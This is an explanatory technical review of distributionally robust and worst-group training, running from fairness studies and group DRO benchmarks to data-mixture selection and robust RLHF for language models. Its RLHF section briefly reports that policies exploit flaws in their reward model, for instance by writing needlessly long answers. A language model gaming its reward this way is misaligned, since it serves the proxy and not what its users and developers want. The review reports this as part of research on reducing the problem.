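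To train the model, they minimize the average of max(0, ℓ − η)², which ignores every example whose loss ℓ is below the cut-off η. For convex losses, a binary search can find the η that matches a given radius. For other models, they suggest tuning η. In a simulation with two groups, ERM's accuracy on the minority fell rapidly after about 300 rounds in most runs, while the robust model's stayed at about 80%.

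### The autocomplete study

Hashimoto and colleagues also tested the idea on people. They trained simple next-word predictors on 366,361 tweets, which earlier researchers had divided into African-American English and Standard American English. They trained one ERM model and one robust model on each of five mixtures of the two. They recruited 1,000 participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each participant retyped ten tweets from one of the two groups using one of the ten predictors, rated the experience from 1 to 5 and said whether they would keep using the system.

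Hashimoto and colleagues used these answers to estimate how satisfaction and retention depend on the mixture of users, then simulated repeated rounds. With the robust model, the minority group had a median satisfaction of 4.0 and a retention rate of 85%, compared with 3.7 and 70% with ERM. The majority's satisfaction and retention fell slightly.

The study is good evidence that the choice of training method can affect how people rate a product. It is weaker evidence about the feedback loop, because nobody left and no model learned from the users who remained. Participants copied tweets assigned to them, so those in the minority condition didn't necessarily speak African-American English. Their comments suggest that they cared more about having slang completed than common words, which the training loss did not take into account.

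Hashimoto and colleagues compare their aim to John Rawls's *difference principle*, which favours arrangements that make the worst-off group as well off as possible. But they warn against using the method for loans, criminal justice or admissions, because the high-loss examples it protects may not match the groups that have suffered discrimination.

### When the worst case changes nothing

*Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (Hu, Niu and colleagues, 2016), presented at the same 2018 conference as Hashimoto and colleagues' paper, makes a more basic objection. Hu and colleagues prove that if the loss simply counts errors, the classifier with the lowest worst-case error over a divergence ball also has the lowest ordinary error. Hu and Hong's result about the commuter who cares only about being late has the same basis.

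Every misclassified example has a loss of 1 and every other example has a loss of 0. The opponent gains nothing by giving different weights to two examples with the same loss, because replacing both weights with their average leaves the expected loss unchanged and, since φ is convex, never increases the divergence. The opponent therefore needs only two weights, one for all the errors and one for all the correct answers. The worst-case error then depends only on the ordinary error rate, and it rises with that rate until it reaches 100%.

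Suppose a minority makes up 10% of the data, and the radius of the chi-square ball is 0.5.

| | Majority error | Minority error | Ordinary error | Worst case over examples | Worst case over groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 5% | 55% | **10%** | **40%** | 25% |
| Classifier B | 12% | 12% | 12% | 44% | **12%** |

If an opponent can reweight individual examples, the robust choice is A, because the opponent puts more weight on B's errors even though they are spread evenly. If the opponent can change only the sizes of the two groups, the robust choice is B.

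The ranking holds only while the worst-case error is below 100%. At a radius of 2, which protects every group that makes up 20% of the data, every classifier with an error rate of at least 20% has a worst-case error of 100%, so the criterion can't rank them.

In practice, training uses a smooth substitute for the error rate, such as log loss. Hu and colleagues prove a similar result for common substitutes, assuming that φ is differentiable, the model can represent any function and the training distribution is known exactly. Suppose 70% of patients with certain symptoms are ill. If the model predicts illness, the healthy patients have the higher loss, so the opponent raises their weight. But if the healthy patients' total weight exceeded that of the ill patients, the model would predict health, and the opponent could then raise the loss by moving weight back to the ill patients. The opponent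 may therefore make the model less confident, but gains nothing by reversing the model's prediction.

With limited models and finite data, robust training can produce a different classifier from empirical risk minimization (ERM). For two classes, Hu and colleagues show that any solution it converges to is also a candidate solution of ERM with a steeper loss, which penalizes large errors more heavily. The steeper loss makes the classifier more sensitive to outliers, and there is no general reason to expect fewer errors after a distribution shift.

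These results don't contradict Hashimoto and colleagues' guarantee, which still bounds the risk of every large enough group. But the bound can be loose, and minimizing it for error rates favours the same classifier as ERM. The autocomplete models were trained to assign high probabilities to words, so their losses varied from example to example, which gave the opponent more variation to exploit.

### Restricting the opponent to groups

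Hu and colleagues' remedy is to let the opponent change only the proportions of groups the user specifies, such as classes, subtypes of a disease, or the times and places of data collection. The distribution within each group stays the same. For a small chi-square ball, the worst-case error is then the ordinary error plus a multiple of the standard deviation of the *group* error rates, so a classifier scores better if it is about equally accurate on every group.

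They compared three ways of training linear classifiers, using a Kullback–Leibler radius of 0.5. The table gives average error rates over 50 random splits for five of the eight data sets, with the classes as groups.

| Data set | Ordinary error: ERM | Example weights | Group weights | Worst case over groups: ERM | Example weights | Group weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 15.3% | 15.4% | 18.7% | 30.4% | 30.4% | 19.1% |
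| Blood | 22.4% | 26.7% | 33.4% | 62.3% | 53.5% | 36.7% |
| Letter | 14.3% | 15.2% | 19.3% | 36.6% | 34.7% | 22.5% |
| MNIST | 10.0% | 11.5% | 12.7% | 14.4% | 15.9% | 13.8% |
| Satimage | 25.2% | 30.8% | 32.2% | 39.5% | 47.9% | 39.6% |

Reweighting individual examples usually helped little or did harm, while reweighting groups lowered the worst-case error on all but one of the eight data sets. Reweighting groups also sometimes lowered ordinary accuracy considerably. Hu and colleagues expected this result, since they evaluated the classifiers with the same groups and radius they had used for training. The experiment doesn't show what happens if a different group grows.

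Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, show that even with a well-chosen set of shifts, DRO does not guarantee small regret under every distribution in the set. For example, every model has a high loss on a group whose labels are partly random, so DRO may concentrate on that group and neglect another whose loss a better model could have reduced.

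### What machine learning kept

Machine learning researchers kept the min–max formula but often dropped the statistical reasons for choosing a particular set. For smaller problems, Namkoong and Duchi set the radius to give a 95% confidence limit on the risk. The theory behind that limit did not hold for the Reuters data, which had too many features, so they set ρ to 50, "somewhat arbitrarily". Dividing ρ by the number of training stories gives a radius of about 0.00007, which, like the shop's radius, is far too small to protect a minority group. Choosing the smallest group worth protecting requires a judgement about people, which cannot be derived from a confidence level.

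Exact solutions also became rarer, because the guarantees for the primal–dual and batch methods require convex losses, which neural networks don't have. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi had already given up control of the radius to make transport balls practical for such networks. With a divergence ball, finding the worst weights for a batch is easy, but training may still stop at a model far from the robust optimum. In 2019, Shiori Sagawa and colleagues applied worst-case training to large neural networks using a short list of named groups, which at least made the worst case directly measurable.

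## Training for the worst group

*Group DRO* trains a model to perform as well as possible on the group where it performs worst. The user divides the training data into named groups, such as patients from different hospitals, and the ambiguity set contains every mixture of them. Hu and colleagues had limited how far the group proportions could move from those in the training data, but group DRO sets no limit, so a group that makes up 1% of the training data could become the whole population.

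### The worst mixture is a single group

Let R_g(θ) be the risk on group g of a model with parameters θ, and let q_g be the group's share of a mixture. Group DRO solves

min over θ of max over q of Σ q_g R_g(θ),

where the shares are non-negative and sum to 1. For a fixed model, the sum is a weighted average of the group risks, so it can't exceed the largest of them. The opponent reaches the largest by giving that group a share of 1. If two groups have risks of 0.2 and 1.0, an equal mixture has a risk of 0.6, but the worst mixture contains only the second group and has a risk of 1.0.

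Training still has to account for the other groups, because the worst group can change as the model changes. In the earlier example of two groups whose correct answers are −1 and 1, the first group is worse off if the model answers 0.1, and the second is worse off if it answers −0.1. The least favourable distribution in that example is an equal mixture of the two groups.

Nicolai Meinshausen and Peter Bühlmann used a similar idea in 2015 for regression on data from varied sources. Their *maximin effects* are the coefficients that maximize the smallest explained variance in any group. In 2019, Mehryar Mohri and colleagues proposed *agnostic federated learning*, in which many devices or institutions train one model without pooling their data. The method minimizes the loss under the worst mixture of these sources, because the mixture in actual use is unknown.

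### The algorithm

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, keep a weight for each group and repeat three steps:

1. Pick a group at random, with equal chances, and draw a training example from it.
2. Multiply the group's weight by e^(ηℓ), where ℓ is the loss on the example and η is a step size, then rescale all the weights to sum to 1.
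3. Adjust the model to lower the loss on the example, by an amount proportional to the group's new weight.

In practice each step uses a batch of examples, so several weights can change at once. Suppose two groups have weights of 0.50 each and average losses of 0.2 and 1.0, and η is 1. The new weights are proportional to 0.50e^0.2 ≈ 0.61 and 0.50e^1 ≈ 1.36, or 0.31 and 0.69 after rescaling. If the losses stayed the same, the second group would have 98% of the weight after five updates. Normally the model improves on that group meanwhile, and experimenters use a much smaller η, such as 0.01.

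Sagawa and colleagues found that an earlier algorithm, which picked the worst group at every step, was unstable in some settings. With gradual updates, they could prove that for convex losses the average of the models over T steps comes within order 1/√T of the lowest possible worst-group risk. Training takes less than 5% longer than with ERM.

The weights can also determine how often the algorithm draws examples from each group. In *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization*, Cairney-Leeming, Sanyal and Lampert (2026) sample groups in proportion to their weights, so a group with a weight of 0.69 would supply 69 of every 100 examples. They do this because training with *differential privacy* caps each example's influence on the model, which can cancel out a large weight.

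### Birds, faces and sentences

Sagawa and colleagues tested group DRO on data with *spurious correlations*, patterns that predict the right answer for most training examples but not all.

| Data set | Task | Misleading clue | Training examples | Smallest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird? | Water or land in the background | 4,795 | 56 waterbirds on land |
| CelebA | Blond or dark hair? | Gender | 162,770 | 1,387 blond men |
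| MultiNLI | Does one sentence follow from another, contradict it or neither? | Words such as "never" | 206,175 | 1,521 pairs where it follows despite such a word |

Each combination of an answer and a clue is a group, so each image data set has four groups and MultiNLI has six. Sagawa and colleagues made Waterbirds by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting 95% of them onto the matching background.

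They started with networks already trained on general images or text, then trained them further in three ways. The first used standard settings. The second raised the usual penalty on large weights by a factor of 1,000 or 10,000. The third used *early stopping*, with one pass through the images instead of 50 or 300, and three passes through the text instead of 20. The table gives accuracy on test data, with the average weighted by group sizes in the training data.

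| Data set | Regularization | Average: ERM | Average: group DRO | Worst group: ERM | Worst group: group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Standard | 97.3% | 97.4% | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| | Strong penalty | 95.7% | 96.6% | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| | Early stopping | 93.8% | 93.2% | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | Standard | 94.8% | 94.7% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| | Strong penalty | 95.8% | 93.5% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
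| | Early stopping | 94.6% | 91.8% | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | Standard | 82.5% | 82.0% | 65.7% | 66.4% |
| | Early stopping | 82.8% | 81.4% | 66.0% | 77.7% |

With standard settings, group DRO did not improve worst-group accuracy on CelebA and barely improved it on MultiNLI. It did improve it on Waterbirds, although Sagawa and colleagues report no improvement in their text. With stronger regularization, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy a great deal and lowered average accuracy by at most 3 points. On MultiNLI, only early stopping produced this gain, and a stronger penalty didn't help.

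### When the model fits every example

Regularization matters because a large network can bring the loss on every training example close to zero. The average loss, both overall and in every group, is then also close to zero. Since losses can't be negative, the model is nearly optimal for both ERM and group DRO. This is an extreme case of Wen and colleagues' dominant model, which no reweighting can improve.

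The near-perfect fit doesn't carry over to new data. On CelebA, both methods classified at least 99.9% of the worst group's training images correctly but only 41.1% of its test images. A network can learn to associate blond hair with women and memorize the 1,387 training images of blond men, which doesn't help it classify new images of blond men.

When regularization prevents a perfect fit, the two methods make different compromises. With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, ERM correctly classified 97.6% of all training images but only 35.7% of those in its worst group. Group DRO reached 97.5% on its worst group, and much more of that accuracy carried over to test images.

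Accuracy still fell between training and test, and it fell more for small groups. The drop was 15.4 points for the smallest Waterbirds group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n_g to each group's training loss, where n_g is the group's size and C is a constant chosen on validation data. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 for a group of 56 and 0.03 for one of 3,498, so the algorithm gives the small group more weight. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose by about one point.

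### Is it enough to balance the groups?

A simpler approach is to give every group the same total weight and keep those weights fixed during training. For convex losses, some set of fixed weights always works as well as group DRO, because the robust model minimizes the average loss under the least favourable mixture of groups. But finding that mixture requires solving the DRO problem first.

For neural networks, suitable fixed weights may not exist. Suppose one model has a loss of 0.6 on both of two groups, and two specialized models each have a loss of 0 on one group and 1 on the other. Group DRO picks the first model. Under any fixed weights, one of the specialized models has an average loss of 0.5 or less, so weighted training never picks the first. (Choosing at random between the specialized models would give both groups an expected loss of 0.5, much as drawing lots helped the organiser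 of the fête.)

In Sagawa and colleagues' own comparison, group DRO had higher worst-group accuracy than sampling the groups equally: 91.4% versus 88.0% on Waterbirds, 88.9% versus 83.3% on CelebA, and 77.7% versus 64.8% on MultiNLI.

In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) repeated the comparison with more tuning. They tried 50 random combinations of settings for each method and data set, ran each combination five times, and chose the one with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data. They also added CivilComments, a set of online comments that a model must classify as toxic or not, where the misleading clue is the mention of groups such as Muslims or women. One balancing method drew examples so that each group appeared equally often, and another discarded examples until every group was as small as the smallest.

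| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 79.7% | 85.5% | 67.6% | 61.3% | 73.5% |
| Equal sampling | 84.3% | 87.6% | 69.6% | **72.0%** | 78.4% |
| Discarding examples | 85.6% | **89.1%** | 68.9% | 71.8% | 78.8% |
| Group DRO | **86.9%** | 87.1% | **78.0%** | 69.9% | **80.5%** |

Discarding examples did about as well as group DRO on three of the four data sets and was about seven times faster. On Waterbirds it left only 224 images, less than 5% of the data. Idrissi and colleagues conclude that either these tasks are too easy or reweighting methods make poor use of the remaining data. ERM also did far better than in Sagawa and colleagues' comparison, where its worst-group accuracy reached only 63.7% on Waterbirds and 47.8% on CelebA. Much of group DRO's original lead over ERM therefore seems to have come from differences in tuning.

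The strongest evidence for group DRO comes from MultiNLI, where it beat the next-best method by 8.4 points. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that the misleading clue in this dataset, the presence of a negation word, is too mild to justify balancing. Only 7% of the sentence pairs contain such a word, so a model has to learn a lot from the other 93%, most of which balancing discards. Group DRO can instead adjust each group's weight according to its loss.

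Discarding data can reduce error on the worst group. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) gives an explanation for linear classifiers that put the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. Only the most extreme examples determine such a boundary. When the data have heavy tails, a large group contains more extreme examples than a small one and pushes the boundary towards the small group. Discarding examples from the large group until the two are equal in size removes this imbalance.

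The groups don't need to be exactly balanced. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, calculated the accuracy of an ideal linear classifier for about 118,000 mixtures of four groups with normally distributed features. Average accuracy across the groups was 92.1% for the balanced mixture and at least 91.8% for a tenth of all the mixtures, some of them far from balanced. Someone collecting more data can therefore look for the group whose data would raise accuracy fastest, which isn't always the smallest group.

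### Retraining only the last layer

The last layer of a neural network classifies an input by taking weighted sums of *features* that the earlier layers extract. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, argue that ordinary training usually extracts the right features but weights them badly.

Their evidence comes from replacing the Waterbirds backgrounds with plain grey. An ERM model trained on the usual mixture had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on ordinary test images and 93.7% on grey ones. Another, trained only on birds against their matching backgrounds, scored 38.4% on ordinary images and 94% on grey ones. It had therefore learned to recognize the birds even though the background alone was enough to classify every training image.

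Their method trains a network by ERM, throws away the last layer and fits a new one to a small data set with equal groups. Fitting the new layer is just logistic regression, with one setting to tune, and takes minutes even for large networks. Kirichenko and colleagues compare worst-group accuracies:

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.9% | 46.9% | 65.9% | 55.6% |
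| New last layer | **92.9%** | 88.3% | 74.7% | **70.1%** |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | **88.9%** | **77.7%** | 69.9% |

The new layer learned from group-labelled validation data, which group DRO used only for choosing settings. This could matter on Waterbirds, where the validation set is much better balanced than the training set. If waterbirds make up the same share of both sets, the validation set has about 140 waterbirds on land, compared with 56 in the training set. Kirichenko and colleagues reply that anyone who has such labels should use them to improve the model, not just to choose its settings.

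The network doesn't always learn the right features for a new last layer to reweight. In one test, each image had a handwritten 0 or 1 above a photograph of a car or truck. When the digit matched the vehicle in every training image, a new last layer couldn't reliably recover the vehicle. When the digit matched in 99% of the images, it nearly could. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) applied the method to medical data and found that it can raise worst-group accuracy, but that the retrained models remain susceptible to spurious correlations.

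### When the weights stop mattering

A large network can fit its training data perfectly in many ways. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under certain conditions, the group weights don't affect which of these fits training finds. The result covers any method that keeps minimizing a weighted average of the losses, as long as each example's weight settles at some positive value.

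The simplest case is a linear model with squared error and more parameters than examples. Each training step adds multiples of the training inputs to the parameters, and the weights on the examples change only those multiples. If the inputs are linearly independent, only one combination of them fits every outcome, so training must end at that combination whatever the weights.

For example, suppose the inputs are (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), with outcomes of 3 and 0. Training that starts from zero ends with the parameters (2, −1, 1), which is twice the first input minus the second. The parameters (3, 0, 0) also fit both examples, but they aren't a combination of the inputs, so no weighting of the examples can make training reach them.

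Zhai and colleagues extend this to very wide networks, which behave almost like linear models during training. They also cover linear classifiers trained with log loss. When a linear boundary can separate the classes, the parameters grow without limit, and their direction approaches that of the boundary with the widest margin. Giving an example a weight of 3 is like including it three times, which doesn't move that boundary, whereas discarding examples can. This fits Idrissi and colleagues' finding that average worst-group accuracy fell by 10.3 points for group DRO with only weak regularization, but by 1.5 points for the method that discards examples.

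A penalty on the parameters changes the result only if it is strong enough to keep the model from fitting the training data closely. Zhai and colleagues prove that if a wide network trained with squared error and a penalty still reaches a training loss below ε, its predictions differ from those of ERM by at most order √ε. In their example, a linear model trained on six images of digits, ERM, fixed weights and group DRO all ended at the same parameters with no penalty or a weak one, and at different parameters with a strong one.

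The theorems assume linear or extremely wide models and unlimited training, so they don't rule out the gains Sagawa and colleagues obtained by stopping early. Zhai and colleagues reply that early stopping works on some easy tasks but that these methods still don't significantly improve on ERM in real applications.

Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, had already traced part of the problem to log loss. For an example with a large margin m, log loss is about e^(−m). Multiplying it by 4 has the same effect as reducing the margin by log 4 ≈ 1.4, which becomes negligible as the margins grow. They proposed a loss that falls more slowly, such as 1/m. If the boundary lies in a gap of width 3 between two examples, and the second has a weight of 4, then 1/m₁ + 4/m₂ is smallest when the margins are 1 and 2. This 1:2 ratio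 stays the same as training continues.

For two classes of very different sizes, Wang and colleagues prove that the widest-margin boundary can have an error rate of at least 12.5% on balanced test data, while their method's error shrinks to zero as the sample grows. But if one class is ten times as common as the other, their method must give each example of the rarer class a weight of about 1,000 instead of the usual 10. In tests with neural networks, the new loss raised accuracy by up to 9% compared with reweighted log loss. Zhai and colleagues list this loss among the promising ways forward.

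### Training without group labels

Labelling the group of every training example is expensive, and sometimes nobody has recorded the relevant attribute. Approximate labels can be enough. On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender with whether the person wore lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, such as glasses. Group DRO trained on the resulting 64 groups reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the original four, compared with 86.7% with the correct labels and 37.8% for ERM.

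*Just Train Twice*, which Evan Liu and colleagues proposed in 2021, needs no group labels in training. It first trains a model briefly by ERM and collects the training examples the model gets wrong. If the model relies on a misleading clue, these should mostly be examples where the clue fails. It then trains a second model on data that repeats each of those examples many times, between 4 and 100 in Idrissi and colleagues' experiments.

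Kirichenko and colleagues list worst-group accuracies for Just Train Twice of 86.7% on Waterbirds and 81.1% on CelebA. Idrissi and colleagues got 85.6% and 75.6%, and their average over four data sets was only 0.6 points above ERM. Balancing the classes, which also needs no group labels, did 2.1 points better than Just Train Twice.

A later method, *Spread Spurious Attribute*, uses a small labelled set to predict the groups of the remaining examples. It reached 89.8% on CelebA, slightly above group DRO. Kirichenko and colleagues also describe a 2023 extension of last-layer retraining that reduces the need for group labels by holding back some training examples at random and giving more weight to those with a high loss.

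Nearly all these methods still use group labels in the validation data to choose settings and decide when to stop. When Idrissi and colleagues tuned for average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell by 19.7 points for Just Train Twice, 15.6 for ERM, 14.9 for group DRO and 10.4 for discarding examples. Worst-group accuracy averaged 65.6% for group DRO with group labels only in the training data, compared with 73.5% for ERM with group labels only in the validation data, so an analyst who can label only a few examples is better off labeling validation examples.

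Even a labelled validation set may contain too few examples of the smallest group to be reliable. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations*, compared correction methods for image classifiers when data were scarce and a misleading clue predicted the label almost as well in the validation data as in the training data. They found that the shortage of minority examples made tuning unreliable. An automated tool for finding the groups also performed poorly with complex features and very small groups.

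In Delzer and Bender's study, methods that use explanations of the model's decisions generally did better than group DRO and last-layer retraining. The most consistent was *counterfactual knowledge distillation*, which adds altered versions of the training images to break the misleading pattern. The comparison is weakened because they applied group DRO to an already biased model, whereas most people use it from the start of training, and because Bender helped to develop counterfactual knowledge distillation.

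### Which groups deserve the weight?

Group DRO can end up training almost entirely on one difficult group. Johnny, Guda and colleagues (2026) faced this risk in *Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification*, which divided chest scans by gender and diagnosis and had only five training examples in one group. They added a penalty of α times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the group weights and equal weights.

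In principle such a penalty keeps the weights spread out. With losses of 0.2 and 1.0 and α = 1, an opponent subject to the penalty does best with weights of 0.31 and 0.69. The single update worked out earlier gave the same weights, but now the opponent would do worse by shifting more weight to the group with the higher loss.

The experiment is weak evidence that the penalty helps. The F1 score (which combines missed cases and false alarms), averaged over the two genders, was 0.804 without the penalty, 0.759 at α = 0.1, 0.815 at α = 0.5 and 0.787 at α = 1. The validation set had only 155 scans, so these differences could easily be chance. Johnny and colleagues' rule for updating the group weights also leaves out the penalty, and the penalty doesn't depend on the model's parameters. In the algorithm as they describe it, the penalty therefore changes neither the weights nor the direction of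 training.

In *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization*, Shen, Lin and Wang (2026) learn the strength of the penalty from validation data. Their penalty is η/2 times the squared distance between the group weights and equal weights. If two groups have losses of 0.2 and 1.0, the opponent puts all the weight on the second group when η is at most 0.8, but only 70% when η is 2. Their algorithm fits the last layer to the training data for a given η, while adjusting η and the rest of the network to lower the worst group's loss on the validation data. This avoids training a separate model for each candidate value of η. When most examples have no group label, a second model estimates which group each belongs to, and the algorithm adjusts that model in the same way as η. Both versions still need group labels for the validation data.

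Agarwal and Zhang's objection to DRO, that it may concentrate on a group no model can predict well, also applies to group DRO. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (Konti, Tschand and colleagues, 2026) considers patients who have had different medical tests. Suppose patients with only a blood pressure reading have a loss of 0.90, which no model could get below 0.85. Patients with a scan have a loss of 0.50, which a better model could reduce to 0.10. Group DRO concentrates on the first group, where it can reduce the loss by at most 0.05.

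Konti and colleagues instead use Agarwal and Zhang's minimax-regret criterion, which compares each group's loss with the lowest loss that group could have. Here, the criterion favours the patients with a scan. On medical data, the worst group's loss was up to 79% lower than with existing methods, although part of the gain may come from a new way of sharing information between groups. The lowest possible losses are unknown, so Konti and colleagues estimate them by cross-validation within each group. An estimate that is too high would make a neglected group seem to have little room to improve, so they subtract a margin for error, which is larger for groups with fewer patients.

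## Worst-case training of language models

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, given the text so far. Developers first *pretrain* it on a large collection of text, then adjust it using people's judgements of its answers. Researchers have tried worst-case training at both stages, with ambiguity sets made of topics, data sources, human preferences or reward functions.

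### Mixtures of topics

Adding text from other subjects can make a language model worse at the subject that matters. Oren, Sagawa and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling*, trained one model on Yelp reviews alone. On new reviews it had a *perplexity* of 32, meaning that its predictions were on average as uncertain as a choice among 32 equally likely words. When news made up 90% of the training text and reviews 10%, the perplexity rose to 43.

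When the opponent could reweight individual sentences, perplexity exceeded 80, because the worst cases were garbled sentences unlike any real use. *Topic CVaR* addresses this by sorting the training sentences into ten topics by the words they contain. The opponent can multiply any topic's share by up to 1/α but can't change the relative weights of sentences within a topic.

Oren and colleagues also subtracted from each topic's loss an estimate of the lowest possible loss for that topic, much as under minimax regret. News is harder to predict than reviews, however good the model. Without the subtraction, the opponent would therefore concentrate on news even if the model had more room to improve on reviews, as in the earlier example of patients with different medical tests. The estimates came from a crude model that predicts each word from the one before it. They are too high, but this does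 no harm if the error is the same for every topic.

Topic CVaR cut the perplexity of 43 by 5.5 points, reversing half of the increase caused by the added news. Oren and colleagues designed this test to suit the method by drawing the reviews from a known part of the training mixture. Even so, the formal guarantee probably didn't cover it. To keep training stable, they let no topic's share grow more than about fivefold, which would raise reviews from 10% to only 50%. Perplexity also fell by 4 points on hotel reviews from TripAdvisor, a source absent from the training text. That is better evidence that the method is useful more widely, although hotel and restaurant reviews have a lot in common.

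### Choosing the data mixture

Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, used group DRO to decide how much text to take from each source, then trained the final model in the ordinary way. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Train a small *reference model* on a default mixture.
2. Train a second small model, the *proxy*, by group DRO. The loss for each source is its *excess loss*, the amount by which the proxy's loss exceeds the reference model's.
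3. Average the source weights over the whole run, discard both small models, and train the large model on text drawn in those proportions.

The reference model plays the same part as the baseline in topic CVaR.

The main test used The Pile, a public collection of text from 22 sources. The small models had 280 million parameters and the large one 8 billion, so the first two steps added only 8% to the computation. The new mixture raised one collection of web pages from 11% to 61% of the text and cut scientific preprints from 10.5% to 0.4%. Average accuracy on five tasks, mostly question answering, rose by 6.5 percentage points. The large model took 75,000 training steps to reach the accuracy that a model trained on the default mixture reached after 200,000.

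Perplexity fell on all 22 sources, including those whose share had shrunk. Xie and colleagues suggest that a model needs few examples of very predictable or very unpredictable text, and that extra text of medium difficulty helps it with everything else.

The gains were smaller on a second collection with only eight sources, where the first mixture did about as well as equal shares of each source. A second round used a reference model trained on the first mixture, and the resulting mixture performed as well as weights that earlier developers had tuned on the test tasks.

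These results support the mixtures more than the minimax reasoning behind them. Group DRO's guarantee applies to the proxy, which is used only to choose the mixture. When the proxy had 1 billion parameters, it did worse than an ordinary model of the same size on all 22 sources. It also favoured a different collection of web text. Yet an 8-billion-parameter model trained on its mixture beat one trained on the default mixture on every source. The Pile's creators had chosen the default by rules of thumb, so it may have been easy to beat.

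### Later tests and rival methods

In *Aioli*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024) compared DoReMi with giving every source an equal share, which requires no extra training runs. Across six combinations of sources, DoReMi lowered average perplexity by 0.2 to 0.4 points in three and raised it by 0.7, 5.3 and 6.9 points in the others. None of the other existing methods they tested beat equal shares in all six either.

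They blame inaccurate assumptions about how the mixture affects each loss. DoReMi's update, for example, treats text from one source as if it affected only that source's loss, but training on encyclopedia articles may well improve predictions on books. Their own method estimates these cross-effects during training, and it beat equal shares in all six cases, by an average of 0.27 points. The test was somewhat unfair to DoReMi, which aims to reduce the worst excess loss rather than average perplexity. The models also had only 160 million parameters.

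*Efficient Online Data Mixing For Language Model Pre-Training* (2023) also adjusts the mixture during training, and reports better efficiency than fixed mixtures. Other methods use no opponent. They train many small models on different mixtures, fit a formula that predicts performance from the mixture, and pick the mixture with the best predicted performance. *GEM* (2026) compares its method with one of these, RegMix, and with DoReMi.

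The Allen Institute for AI used the regression approach for Olmo 3, its family of open models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026) explain in *Olmix* that the aim was to minimize *average* loss over a set of tasks. Under their rule, a mixture of 24 topics requires about 75 small models, while DoReMi requires two. They accept that DoReMi has worked in some settings but describe the regression approach as generally simpler to implement.

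It is unclear whether other leading developers use DoReMi. Most of the researchers who wrote the DoReMi paper were at Google DeepMind at the time, but that doesn't show that the company used the method for any model it released.

### How a policy exploits its reward

After pretraining, developers often show people two answers to the same prompt and record which one they prefer. A *reward model* learns a score r for each answer, usually by assuming that

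P(a preferred to b) = 1/(1 + e^(−(r(a) − r(b)))).

When one answer scores one point higher than another, people choose it 73% of the time. The language model, called the *policy* in this setting, then learns to give answers with high scores. This method is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. *Direct preference optimization* fits the policy to the comparisons without a separate reward model.

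The reward model is only an estimate, and training draws the policy towards answers whose scores are too high. If the reward model slightly overrates long answers, the policy learns to write needlessly long ones. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) cites a 2023 experiment by Leo Gao and others as clear evidence of this problem. As training went on, the score from the reward model used in training kept rising, while the score from a stronger reward model rose at first and then fell.

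### Groups, comparisons and tokens

A single reward model can introduce error by averaging over people who disagree. Suppose 70% of annotators give short answers a score of 1 and the other 30% give them 0, while everyone gives medium-length answers 0.6. Short answers have the higher average, 0.7, but medium-length ones are better for the worst-off group. *Group-robust preference optimization*, a 2024 method, maximizes performance for the worst-off group but requires knowing which group each person belongs to. Sahu and Wells (2026), in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, describe another 2024 method that fits a mixture of reward models to the comparisons and trains the policy for the worst case among them.

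Sahu and Wells put a ball around the comparisons. They train the policy by regression so that changes in its log-probabilities for two answers match the difference in the answers' rewards. With a Kullback–Leibler or chi-square ball, training gives more weight to the comparisons that the policy fits worst. With a Wasserstein ball, training penalizes how sharply the loss responds to changes in the comparisons.

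For linear rewards and a correspondingly simple policy with d parameters, they prove that the squared error in the parameters shrinks like d/n with n comparisons. Earlier bounds for robust direct preference optimization shrank like √(d/n), so quadrupling the data halved the bound instead of quartering it. The error is measured from the parameters that would be best for the same ball with unlimited data. The theorem doesn't show that the ball contains the preferences of future users.

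Sahu and Wells report better results than earlier methods on mixtures of preferences not seen in training. Like reweighting methods in general, their approach is sensitive to wrong labels, because a comparison in which someone clicked the wrong answer fits badly and so gains weight. They mention a separate method that treats wrong labels as rare outliers.

Jin, Hu and Paschalidis (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF*, reweight parts of answers. They split each answer into at most eight spans, at points where the model had chosen a token (a word or piece of a word) to which it gave a probability below 5%. A span has a high loss if its tokens earned less reward than expected, and the opponent shifts weight towards high-loss spans within a small ball. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems and compared the method with and without the opponent.

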